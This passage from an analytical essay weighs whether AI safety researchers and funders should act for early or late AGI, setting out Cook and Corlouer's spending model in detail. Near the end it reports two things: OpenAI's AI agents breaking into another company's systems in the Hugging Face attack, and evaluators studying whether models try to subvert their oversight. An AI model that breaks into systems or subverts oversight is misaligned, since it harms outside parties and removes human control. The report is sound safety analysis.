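So far we have assumed that emergency work is useless if AGI arrives late. Ryan Greenblatt expects it to stay fairly useful, and thinks that work aimed at late AGI tends in practice to transfer less well to early AGI. Forethought argues that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that could move on to other problems if AGI takes longer. Better security at AI companies and independent testing of AI models would also remain useful.

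If emergency work also has some value when AGI arrives late, that value adds to the 2.33 points that postponing the project would have to lose to justify doing the project first. In the earlier two-project example, the value was 0.7 points, which raises the required loss to 3.03. The project adds only 3 points, so the researcher should do the emergency work first even if waiting would make the project worthless.

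But emergency work can also do harm if AGI comes late. If an advocate warns politicians of an imminent danger that doesn't materialise, they may ignore her next warning. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. People may also give up too much for short-term influence. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about companies sacrificing their principles to appeal to whoever is in government, and about safety advocates doing the same to appeal to the leading companies. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, both the government and the leading companies may be different by then. Belief in short timelines can also lead people to build frontier AI themselves in the hope of making it safer, which may bring AGI closer.

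If such harms subtract half a point when AGI arrives late, the required loss falls from 2.33 to 1.83 points. A project worth 3 points would then have to lose 61% of its value through waiting, instead of 78%. Greenblatt accepts that people working on short timelines should think about such downsides, but he doesn't usually expect them to be large. He is probably right about technical work such as testing and security, because its usefulness doesn't depend on a date, but public campaigns built around a particular year are much riskier.

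### Handing unfinished research to AI

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that partial progress on unfinished research is valuable even if AI takes over the research within years or months. People can hand the work to AI systems, and he argues that how well they can direct those systems depends on how well they already understand the problem. He has in mind subjects such as decision theory and the theory of agents. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a weaker example because it may have practical uses soon anyway.

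One commenter on Nesov's essay agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. The researcher's project would then be worth 0.3 points if AGI arrives early, or 0.21 in expectation, and the loss from postponement would have to exceed 1.63 points instead of 2.33. The commenter also warned that a flawed research agenda could mislead AI systems, and that researchers who enjoy theory have an obvious motive for believing Nesov's argument.

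The hand-over will happen only if someone runs the research. Another commenter thought that company leaders would decide what their AI systems work on, so theorists should concentrate on making their agendas credible to those leaders. A third replied that outsiders could do the work themselves, because companies sell access to models close to the best they have. Others doubted that this access would last, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or offer their most capable models only to large, trusted customers. In any of these cases, a researcher who hopes for a hand-over, rather than expecting to finish the job herself, should state the open problems clearly, work out how to check proposed solutions, and leave heavy engineering until AI makes it easy.

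Mathematics provides some evidence from 2026 about what AI could take over. An AI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, by connecting two areas that mathematicians had not known to be related. Ord told Wiblin in July that he found this impressive, but that AI had not yet shown that it could choose which questions are interesting or invent new branches of mathematics. If he is right, human theorists can contribute by finding good questions and concepts for AI systems to work on.

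The evidence is less encouraging for research whose results are hard to check. Ord attributes much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding to training on problems with checkable answers. Many alignment questions have no such answers. When he discusses a subject with a leading model, he expects at least one blatant error per hour, plus others that a non-specialist would miss. He also warns that AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic therefore suggests that a hand-over could be near, but not that AI will do alignment research well.

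One consequence of Nesov's argument weakens the case for starting now. If AI can complete years of theoretical work in months, it will also be able to do so shortly before a late AGI arrives. The researcher could then postpone her theory and lose less than if humans had to do every step. Work that depends on the passage of time is harder to catch up on. One commenter's example is research on ageing, which needs observations of the same people over many years. Ord makes a similar point about trust and experience in organisations, since no number of AI copies can live through events that haven't happened yet. Students, institutions and relationships with Chinese researchers may therefore need an early start more than theory does.

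Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, also favours long-term research, but mainly because he expects AGI late. His estimates, which he calls very rough, are a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075. That is later than even the median from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though he also uses a demanding definition: AI that affects the world as profoundly as humanity does, and by the same means. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the researcher's project would be worth starting now if postponing it lost at least 0.11 of its 3 points. With her own 70%, the loss would have to be at least 2.33 points, so she can't adopt his conclusion without also accepting his forecast.

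The researcher can also use an argument from Benson-Tilsen, who thinks that nobody could solve alignment within five years, and that people who cannot help if AGI comes that soon should work on what would help in twenty or fifty. He adds that if every funder supports only the few projects at the top of a shared list, slow projects get nothing and researchers stop proposing them. Someone who thinks early AGI is more likely can accept both points. If the researcher's best emergency work would add only 0.1 points instead of 1, the slow project would have to lose just 0.23 points through waiting for starting it now to be the better choice. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI after 2036, it would lose that much if she waited about a year and a half.

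## A model of how fast to spend on AGI safety

A funder who holds back a grant this year can invest the money and later spend it on whatever turns out to matter, so she usually loses less by waiting than someone who delays founding a field. But any money she still holds when AGI arrives may come too late to help. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model to find the best balance between spending and saving. The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AGI safety and chooses how much to spend each year up to 2100.

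The funder can buy research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is her degree of control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or legislation. The model tracks her capital, *M*, and her stocks of research, *R*, and influence, *I*, from year to year.

### Capital, research and influence

If the funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* on influence, her capital changes at the rate

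M′ = rM − x − y.

The funder's capital grows by a fraction *r* each year and shrinks by whatever she spends. Cook and Corlouer start her with $4 billion and set *r* at 20%, falling towards 8.5% over about ten years. The 8.5% is the historical return on shares in large American companies. The 20% comes from the growth of wealth in the effective altruism community between 2015 and 2022, and is higher because it also includes money from new donors.

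With Cook and Corlouer's guesses filled in, the stock of research changes at the rate

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R.

The first term is the research that this year's spending buys. Returns diminish within each year, so the same money buys more research if it is spread over several years. $100 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year, ignoring interest. The second term is the research that goes out of date, at 3% a year, so half of the stock is useless after 23 years. In the general version, existing research can also make new research cheaper or more expensive, but Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect is larger and assumed that they cancel out.

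The equation for influence is

I′ = c·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I.

Returns diminish faster for influence, and doubling yearly spending buys only 1.15 times as much of it. The factor I^0.3 means that a funder who already has influence gains more of it easily, because people with a good reputation find it easier to persuade others. Influence also fades quickly, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. A funder who stopped spending for ten years would keep about 74% of her research but only 8% of her influence.

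The factor *c*, which represents competition, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more groups try to influence AI developers and more developers appear. The equation implies that the price of influence rises by much more than the factor of 50 that Cook and Corlouer describe. With an exponent of 0.2, a funder has to spend 32 times as much to make up for a halving of *c*, so if she doesn't buy influence early, it is almost impossible to buy later.

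To estimate the stocks in 2022, they started from the $243.5 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had granted for work on AI risk since 2015. They assumed this was two-thirds of all such spending, which implied totals of about $198 million for research and $167 million for influence.

### From preparedness to the chance of success

Preparedness, *S*, combines the two stocks:

S = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3).

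The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make research somewhat more important than influence, and the exponent of 0.3 makes it hard to do without either. With 100 units of each, preparedness is 100. With 200 units of research and no influence, preparedness is 36, and with 200 units of influence and no research, it is 9. Cook and Corlouer think that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

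The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t* is the success curve from before,

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S(t) − S₀))).

The funder chooses her spending to make the following total as large as possible:

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt.

This is the total described earlier, which sums the chance of success at each date, weighted by the probability density of arrival, *p*(*t*), and discounted for delay. At a discount rate *d* of 2%, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. Without the discount, *U* would be the overall probability that AGI arrives and goes well. Money the funder has left when AGI arrives adds nothing to *U*.

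### How the calculation finds a schedule

The funder is choosing a whole path of spending, and each year's choice affects what she can do later. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of such choices, handles this by giving every stock a value at every date, namely how much one more unit of it at that date would add to *U*. On the best schedule, the last dollar must do equal good whether she spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. If it did more good in one use, she could improve the schedule by moving money there. For research, the condition is

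0.3·x^(−0.7) × value of a unit of research = value of a saved dollar.

In a simple case, suppose only research matters, it never goes out of date, and the funder knows when AGI will arrive. A unit of research is then equally valuable at any time before that date, but a saved dollar loses value as the date approaches because it has less time to earn interest. At 8.5% interest, spending another dollar and saving it remain equally valuable only if her spending rises by about 12% a year. Her initial spending rate is 2.4% of her capital a year if AGI is 25 years away, 8% if it is ten years away, and 18% if it is five years away.

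A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive has another reason to spend early. Research that exists in 2027 helps if AGI arrives in any later year, but research she buys in 2040 is useless if AGI arrived in 2035.

The full model can't be solved with a formula, so a computer has to search for a schedule that starts from the stocks of 2022, satisfies the conditions at every date and leaves no money unspent at the end. Every best schedule satisfies these conditions, but so may one that is only better than similar schedules. The S-shaped success curve makes such schedules likely. Cook and Corlouer used extra optimisation methods to avoid them, but acknowledge that the program doesn't always find the best schedule.

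### The spending rates

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well. The chance was 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case, and the success curve was also less steep in the harder cases. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

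| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% or 8% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

The published figures for the hard case are inconsistent. For a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer give about 8% in one place and 6% in another, and for a 2050 median they give 5%, 6.5% and 9%, so it is unclear whether the best spending rate keeps falling as the median moves from 2040 to 2050. All of these figures are above 3% a year, the most they estimated the AI safety community was spending.

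In every case, spending splits about equally between research and influence, but spending on influence drops faster after 2030 as competition makes it more expensive. If AGI safety is harder, the best spending rate is higher when the median AGI timeline is 2030 but lower when the median is later, probably because a funder with more time can build up her capital for a larger effort.

A funder can spend at a high rate and still grow her fund. While capital grows at close to 20% a year, she can spend 12% and have more money every year. If her median date for AGI is 2030, she spends faster than her capital grows, so the fund shrinks from the start.

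The imagined researcher gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years. If she managed the whole community's money, her position would be closest to the first column, since 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. With their other inputs, the best spending rate in the model would be roughly 25–35% of the fund each year. Spending at that rate is the opposite of betting money on late arrival, although saving is better in the model under some combinations of inputs.

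### How much the right schedule gains

To see how much the schedule matters, Cook and Corlouer compared their results with a funder who always spends 4% of her capital each year, half on research and half on influence. The table shows how much the better schedule increases *U*.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
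| Hard | 12% | 6% | 1.6% |

These are proportional gains, rounded. If always spending 4% led to a value of 20% for *U*, a gain of 39% would raise it to about 28%, and a gain of 1.6% would raise it to 20.3%. The gains are minimum estimates, partly because the program may have missed better schedules. (For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer also mention a gain of about 30%, twice the figure in their table.)

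Diminishing returns keep the gains modest. Tripling yearly spending from 4% to 12% buys only 1.39 times as much research and 1.25 times as much influence in that year. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the 4% rule comes within about 2% of the best schedule found, so the confusion over the right rate in that case matters little in practice.

The best schedule is also usually 5–15% better than spending only what the fund earns, which keeps the fund the same size. The gain is largest when the funder should spend a great deal immediately, as in the hard case with a 2030 median.

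Small errors in the forecast also matter little. In an extension of the model, a funder is unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. If her confidence in either changes by less than ten percentage points, recalculating the schedule gains her almost nothing. If she goes from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other, changing the schedule raises *U* by roughly 20–40%.

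The size of the fund matters more than small changes to the spending schedule. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, *U* is 0.317. Halving the starting capital lowers *U* to 0.219, and multiplying it by ten raises *U* to 0.668. Starting with 10% more money raises *U* by about 5%.

### What changes the best rate

The funder should spend more now if the discount rate is higher or if returns diminish more slowly. If capital grows more slowly, the best spending rate falls, but in Cook and Corlouer's tests it stayed above both the growth rate and the community's actual spending rate. If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend heavily to get enough influence, because she starts with much more research. If they are perfect substitutes, she should spend nearly everything on research, which is cheaper.

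Cook and Corlouer also tested what they call highly serial research, which becomes harder as the field advances because progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. The best spending rate rose, but it also rose when they made research easier as the field advanced. The result for serial research surprised them, and they left it for later work.

This only partly tests the earlier argument that serial work needs an early start. In the model, serial research becomes more expensive, but enough money can still buy any amount of it in a year. Modeling a step that takes ten years regardless of spending would require a different equation.

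### Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs

These results all assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is, how fast money grows and how quickly returns diminish. In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation that draws nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, and used it to look for spending rules that do well on average. Among rules that spend the same share of capital every year, the best rate was 4–6%. When he let the rate change once, the best rule was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

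These rates are far below the 25–35% for a 2030 median, and they are safer guides for a funder who isn't sure of the inputs. They also give less reason to criticize the community's spending, because the 4% rule, which did poorly in some earlier comparisons, is within the best range for a fixed rate. If the community's true rate was 3% or less, it was still spending too little, but not by much. Cook used few random samples and calls the results preliminary.

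An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives lower rates under different assumptions. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend, and AGI goes well only if they have paid for enough research, but nobody knows how much is enough. If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI hasn't arrived.

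The difference comes partly from what happens to leftover money. In the earlier model, donors can use leftover money to do good after a successful AGI arrives, so they have a reason not to spend everything on safety. A draft without this assumption led to much higher spending, sometimes 100% of the budget in one decade. Whether a funder should spend 5% or 30% a year depends partly on whether money will still be useful after AGI. Cook later guessed that money most likely won't be useful then and that donors should give more aggressively.

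### Building capacity before using it

In a second version of the model, Cook and Corlouer replace money with capacity, *K*, which includes people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. This version suits individuals and teams better. They can let their capacity grow, or use it up at a rate *x* to produce direct work, *C*, such as adding safety features to current AI systems or asking developers for favours:

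K′ = rK − x

C′ = c·x^0.3 − 0.5C.

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later. Direct work is useful immediately but goes out of date quickly, with only 37% still useful after two years. The chance of success follows another S-shaped curve, this time depending only on direct work. Competition again makes the work harder, though *c* never falls below 0.5, because some tasks don't involve persuading anyone.

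If the median arrival date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to use no more than about 3% of capacity a year on direct work and let the rest grow. If the median is 2030, the figure is 5–10%. In every case, the most intense period of direct work comes after the most likely arrival year.

Saving one's greatest effort until after the most likely date for AGI does seem absurd, and one commenter wondered whether this result was a reductio ad absurdum of the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly probability of AGI arriving declines, after allowing for the discount. If a team will be 20% stronger next year and AGI is only 5% less likely to arrive next year than this year, the team should keep growing.

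In a distribution with a long right tail, the most likely year for AGI comes long before the median. For a 2040 median, the curve that Cook and Corlouer used peaks in about 2027, and AGI has an 87% chance of arriving after that. A team that made its greatest effort in 2027 would therefore probably be too early.

The growth rate is the weaker part of their argument. On the same curve, the yearly probability of AGI never falls by more than about 6% a year, so with 20% growth there is always a reason to wait. The build-up can stop only when the success curve flattens or the calculation ends. Thirty years of 20% growth would multiply capacity more than 200 times, which is hard to believe of a community that depends on finding able people. If growth slowed sooner, the intense period should come sooner.

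*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives a similar result for labour, in reply to a commenter's question. With 20% growth, a median timeline of 2050 and 1% of the necessary labour available at the start, the best plan was to spend every decade until 2050 recruiting and training people, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The agreement is weak evidence for the plan, because both calculations assume that growth stays fast for decades.

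Both versions of Cook and Corlouer's model also make AGI very unlikely in the first few years, because the curve fitted to the forecasts starts at zero. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving those years more probability would mean using more capacity at the start. This matters far more now than in 2022. A team that accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast can't leave most of its capacity to grow.

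### What the model leaves out

The model can account for research by outsiders only through crude adjustments, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. A user can assume that outside research grows in proportion to the funder's own stock of research, but this makes research grow explosively. Or she can raise the discount rate to allow for someone else solving the problem, which treats other people's progress as a complete surprise. Neither approach fits 2026 well, when AI companies do a lot of safety research themselves.

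Cook and Corlouer assumed that spending can't delay AGI. They expected this assumption to matter only for longer timelines, because they thought funders could do little to delay an early arrival. The model would undervalue spending on influence if that spending could help bring about an international slowdown.

Cook and Corlouer also treat AI progress and safety research as independent. AI systems can speed up safety research, which is a reason to save money until better systems are available. But faster AI progress can also make existing research out of date sooner. They didn't expect leaving out these effects to matter much on balance. The omission looks more serious now that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

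The economist Philip Trammell, who has built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, is worried by the assumption of a single funder. He thinks Cook and Corlouer's approach is largely right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and can ignore how others react. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider that other donors may give less when she gives more, which makes the problem one of game theory. Cook agrees that this is a fair point, but thinks a single funder is a good enough approximation because the main donors share the same goal.

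Trammell also thought that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. For example, the value it assigns to money spent after a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive depends on whether the money is counted in dollars or in millions of dollars, which it shouldn't. The main results don't include such a warning, so this error doesn't affect them. Cook has not recalculated the results that it does affect.

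Another difficulty is that, in the model, extra spending always does some good, though with diminishing returns. One commenter thought that lowering the standard for grants enough to spend at the recommended rate would clearly be a terrible idea, and suspected that it would do harm, for instance by giving effective altruists a reputation for wasting money. He also thought that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile. Cook and Corlouer admit that grant-makers had too few large, promising projects and too little time to assess proposals. They expected returns to diminish less steeply once new organisations existed, which is a reason to fund such organisations early and save some of the remaining money for them.

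The inputs are the most uncertain part of the model. Users can set about 40 of them. Cook chose the published values and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. His 90% range for starting capital is $1 billion to $15 billion, and his range for the yearly growth of money is 5% to 40%.

One of the model's inputs, the effective altruism community's wealth, was out of date within weeks. Cook put it at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his fortune, the community's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015 instead of roughly 20%, and the 15% share that Cook assigned to AGI safety would have been about $2.3 billion.

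## When the model recommends saving

In Cook and Corlouer's model, saving money in case AGI arrives late is usually a mistake for a funder who expects it soon. They find an exception when three conditions hold. First, the chance of success must start low but rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness she can afford within a few decades. Second, the discount rate must be low. Third, influence over AI developers must either stay affordable or matter little compared with research.

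The exception is rare because these conditions have to hold together, so believing that early success is nearly hopeless isn't enough.

### The example with a 2030 median

Cook and Corlouer illustrate the exception with a funder whose median date for AGI is 2030. They describe the problem as hard both here and in the results where a funder with the same median should spend about 35% of the fund each year, but the two cases use different inputs. The table compares them with a third case, in which a funder with a 2050 median should spend quickly. The table's last three rows follow from the success curve.

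| | Hard, 2030 median: spend | Hard, 2030 median: save | Medium, 2050 median: spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | 4% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Steepness of the success curve, *l* | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Substitutability of research and influence | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 0 |
| Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance | 64 units | 69 units | 22 units |
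| Gain from one more unit at the start | 0.19 points | 0.01 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain from one more unit at 50% | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

In both hard cases, the funder is 60 to 70 units of preparedness away from an even chance of success. In the standard case, a unit near the midpoint of the curve is worth 6.5 times as much as a unit at the start. In the saving example, it is worth 250 times as much. A little preparedness therefore achieves almost nothing if AGI comes soon, but the same amount can achieve a great deal later as part of a larger effort.

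Substitutability measures how well research can replace influence. When it is 1, enough of either can make up for having none of the other. When it is 0 or below, preparedness is zero unless the funder has both. With 200 units of research and no influence, preparedness is 36 at the standard value of 0.3 and 106 at 0.8. The funder in the saving example can therefore wait while influence becomes expensive and put her money into research.

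The discount rate appears in print as 0.5, which must mean 0.5% a year. At 50% a year, success ten years from now would count for less than 1% as much as success today, and nobody would save for it.

The example is a bet on an unlikely case. Cook and Corlouer fit a distribution with a 2030 median and a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which leaves only about a 12% chance that AGI arrives after 2040.

Cook and Corlouer ask users to set aside the possibilities that AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does, and to enter the chance of success in the remaining case, where effort can matter. An input of 0.1% can therefore be less pessimistic than it seems. Someone who gives 20% to success regardless of effort and 30% to failure regardless of effort could enter 0.1% for the rest and still think that AGI has about a 20% chance of going well. Leaving out the first two possibilities doesn't change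 the best schedule, because spending cannot affect them.

She can't ignore the possibility that the problem is easier than she thinks but still needs work, because spending could make a difference in that case.

### Two periods and four units of money

A simpler example, not taken from Cook and Corlouer, shows what each condition does. A funder has four units of money. She can spend them now or save them for a second period, when they will have doubled to eight. AGI has a 70% chance of arriving early, before she can spend anything in the second period, and a 30% chance of arriving late, after she has spent everything. Preparedness, *S*, is the total she has spent by the time AGI arrives. The steepness, *l*, is 1, and the difficulty, *S*₀, is 7, so seven units of spending give an even chance of success.

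If she spends everything now, *S* is 4 no matter when AGI arrives, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. If she saves everything, her chance of success is 0.09% if AGI arrives early and 73% if it arrives late. Her overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.09% + 0.3 × 73%, or 22%. She should save, even though AGI will probably arrive before she can use the money.

| | Spend all now | Half and half | Save all |
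|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case, *S*₀ = 7 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 22% |
| Easier problem, *S*₀ = 3 | 73% | 47% | 33% |
| *S*₀ = 7, but prices double as well | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Very hard problem, *S*₀ = 20 | 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 0.0002% |

In the standard case, saving everything is better than spending everything if the chance of late arrival is above about 6%. At 10%, which may be closer to what the AI Futures Project's November forecast implies for arrival after 2036, saving everything gives 7.4%, compared with 4.7% for spending everything. A forecast of early arrival is therefore not enough to rule out saving, and the other conditions matter more.

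**A low chance of success now.** When *S*₀ is 3, four units are enough to make success likely, so the funder should spend them now, while they can help whether AGI arrives early or late. If she saves everything, she has almost no chance of success under early arrival, so her overall chance can't be much higher than the probability of late arrival, here 30%. Spending now is better once it gives her an overall chance above about 30%.

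She also has to be fairly sure that the problem is hard. If she thinks *S*₀ could be either 7 or 3, she should spend now once the chance that it is 3 exceeds about 30%.

Her budget matters for the same reason. With eight units instead of four, and *S*₀ at 7, spending everything now gives 73% and saving everything gives 30%. Cook and Corlouer find the same pattern in their full model, where a funder with ten times the standard capital moves to the steep part of the curve right away, and one with a tenth of it saves to get there later. A sound case for saving can therefore fail once a small fund has grown, even if nothing else has changed.

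With *S*₀ at 20, saving is about 16 times as good as spending, but it still gives less than a one in 500,000 chance of success. A funder facing these odds should look for a different way to help, such as delaying AGI. Yudkowsky's 2022 view of humanity's chances is closer to this case than to the one in which saving works. The bet on long timelines makes sense only for someone who is pessimistic about early AGI but thinks that several times today's effort could make success likely.

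**A low discount rate.** The less likely late arrival is, the lower the discount rate must be for saving to be the better choice. At a 30% chance of late arrival, the rate hardly matters in this example, because saving is better as long as late success counts for at least 16% as much as early success. At a 10% chance, late success has to count for at least 61% as much. In that case, if the late date is 30 years after the early one, the funder should save at the example's rate of 0.5% a year, because late success counts for 86% as much. At the standard rate of 2% it counts for 55%, so she should spend.

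Saving works only if influence stays affordable. If prices double while her money doubles, the saved money buys only four units later, and it buys nothing if AGI comes early. At 70/30 odds, saving wins only if the money buys at least a third more in the second period than it does now. At the 8.5% long-run return that Cook and Corlouer assume, money doubles in about eight years, so prices can rise by no more than about 5% a year. This condition disappears if the funder can switch to something that has not become more expensive, which is why high substitutability can still make saving worthwhile.

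### All or nothing, or a steady rate

Splitting the money is a poor compromise in the two-period example. Spending half and saving half gives 8.5%, well below 13.4%, the average of the results for spending everything and saving everything. If the chance of late arrival is 6.4%, spending everything and saving everything each give 4.7%, while splitting the money gives only 2.3%.

Splitting the money does badly because of increasing returns. On the lower part of the success curve, each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the chance of success by nearly the same factor, about 2.7. If AGI arrives late, the first two units add 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success, while the last two of eight add 46. Money helps most when preparedness is already high, so the funder does best to concentrate it on one case.

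The full model also includes diminishing returns to each year's spending, which weigh against saving everything. Suppose *x* units spent in one period buy *x*^0.3 units of research, using Cook and Corlouer's exponent. Spending all four units now buys 1.52 units of research, while saving them until they double to eight buys 1.87 later. Spending two units now and saving the other two buys 1.23 now and 2.75 in total by the late date, nearly 50% more than saving everything. If AGI came early, this split would still provide about four-fifths of the research that spending everything now would.

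With this exponent, the first dollars spent in any year buy a lot of research, so the best schedule includes some spending every year. In the full model, betting on late arrival means spending slowly for some years and then faster.

Which force is stronger depends on where the funder is on the success curve. Cook and Corlouer describe a "sweet spot" for the bet. If the funder can push the chance of success up to the steep part of the curve, she should spend at a high rate until she gets there. If no amount of spending this century would get her off the flat part, she should spend more steadily, because her main remaining concern is to avoid wasting money by spending too much in any one year.

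Increasing returns also reverse the advice to support whatever others neglect, because on the lower part of the success curve a small donor should do what the others are doing. In the two-period example, if everyone else spends their four units now, a small donor adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of success per unit by spending now and about 2.7 by saving. If everyone else saves, she adds about 6 by spending now and about 12 by saving. If all the donors saved, the chance of success would rise from 4.7% to 22%, but a donor who saves alone does less good than one who spends now with the others. Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't face this problem because she controls all the money.

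### Spending early for a late arrival

Cook and Corlouer also describe the opposite bet, in which a funder who expects AGI late should spend quickly now. A very high discount rate is enough to justify this. It can also make sense when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence quickly fades or becomes more expensive. Their example assumes a median AGI date of 2050, medium difficulty and a substitutability of about zero.

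Suppose a funder starts with equal stocks of research and influence, then buys no influence for ten years and has only 8% of her original influence left. If substitutability is about zero, she would need 5.3 times her original stock of research to be as well prepared as she was at the start. If it is 0.8, as in the saving example, she would need only 1.8 times.

Rising prices are a reason to buy early. In the two-period example, if prices double as fast as savings do, spending now is better than saving, even for someone who gives late arrival a 99% chance. Prices could rise this way if, for example, governments and large corporations began competing to influence AI developers.

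Quick fading has the same effect in the full model, though this is less obvious, since influence bought in 2026 will be nearly gone by 2040. In a two-period version with a 70% chance of late arrival, doubled prices, and half of any early purchase lost before the second period, the funder does better by waiting (3.3% versus 1.9%). The results presumably differ because the full model has many possible arrival dates. If research is useless without influence, the funder needs some influence in every year when AGI might arrive, so she has to keep replacing what she loses. Letting it run down also makes it harder to rebuild.

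Cook and Corlouer think this bet deserves more investigation because the opportunity exists only now. A funder who mistakenly saves for a few years still has her money, but influence may have become unaffordable by then.

### Do the conditions for saving hold in 2026?

Whether the first condition holds depends on the funder's own view of the problem. The other conditions look less likely to hold. The saving example uses a discount rate of 0.5%, the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's 90% range of 0.5% to 5%. A rate that low is hard to defend because it has to include the chance that other people solve the problem first, and AI companies now do a lot of safety research.

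Their estimates don't support cheap influence either, since their 90% range for its eventual cost is 10 to 1,000 times the 2015 level. The saving example avoids this problem by assuming that research can largely replace influence, so the bet depends on whether someone with good research and little access could still make AGI go well. Events since September 2026 provide some evidence about that.

#### Access to AI developers

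In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether AI models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and under control.

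The access OpenAI gives assessors is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

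Outsiders can't get this kind of access just by paying for it. The companies chose groups that had spent years building expertise and a reputation. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, and Apollo Research had already tested OpenAI's methods for preventing its models from scheming. An established relationship also brings better terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Cook and Corlouer make a similar assumption in their model, that influence is easier to gain for those who already have some. A funder who had saved her money while these groups were establishing themselves could not have bought the same position for a new group this autumn.

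Access can also disappear quickly. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. Boise State Public Radio reports that one of them had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. An outside group that depends on a few sympathetic insiders can lose much of its influence when they leave. Cook and Corlouer's half-life of 2.8 years seems reasonable for this kind of influence, and possibly too long.

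Access widened in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, contrary to the model's assumption that access becomes steadily harder to get. A funder with spare money could have helped a suitable group expand then, which is an argument for keeping some cash available, but the group had to exist already. Anthropic also wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially, so outside donors have something useful to pay for now.

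Access doesn't guarantee influence, either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI and stood by their findings. But Reuters reports that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted their report. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. This makes influence over developers less valuable than you'd expect from the number of agreements, but it doesn't make research a better substitute for that influence. Without access, independent researchers can't examine the unreleased models that matter most, and they have no assurance that developers will use what they find.

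#### The price of political influence

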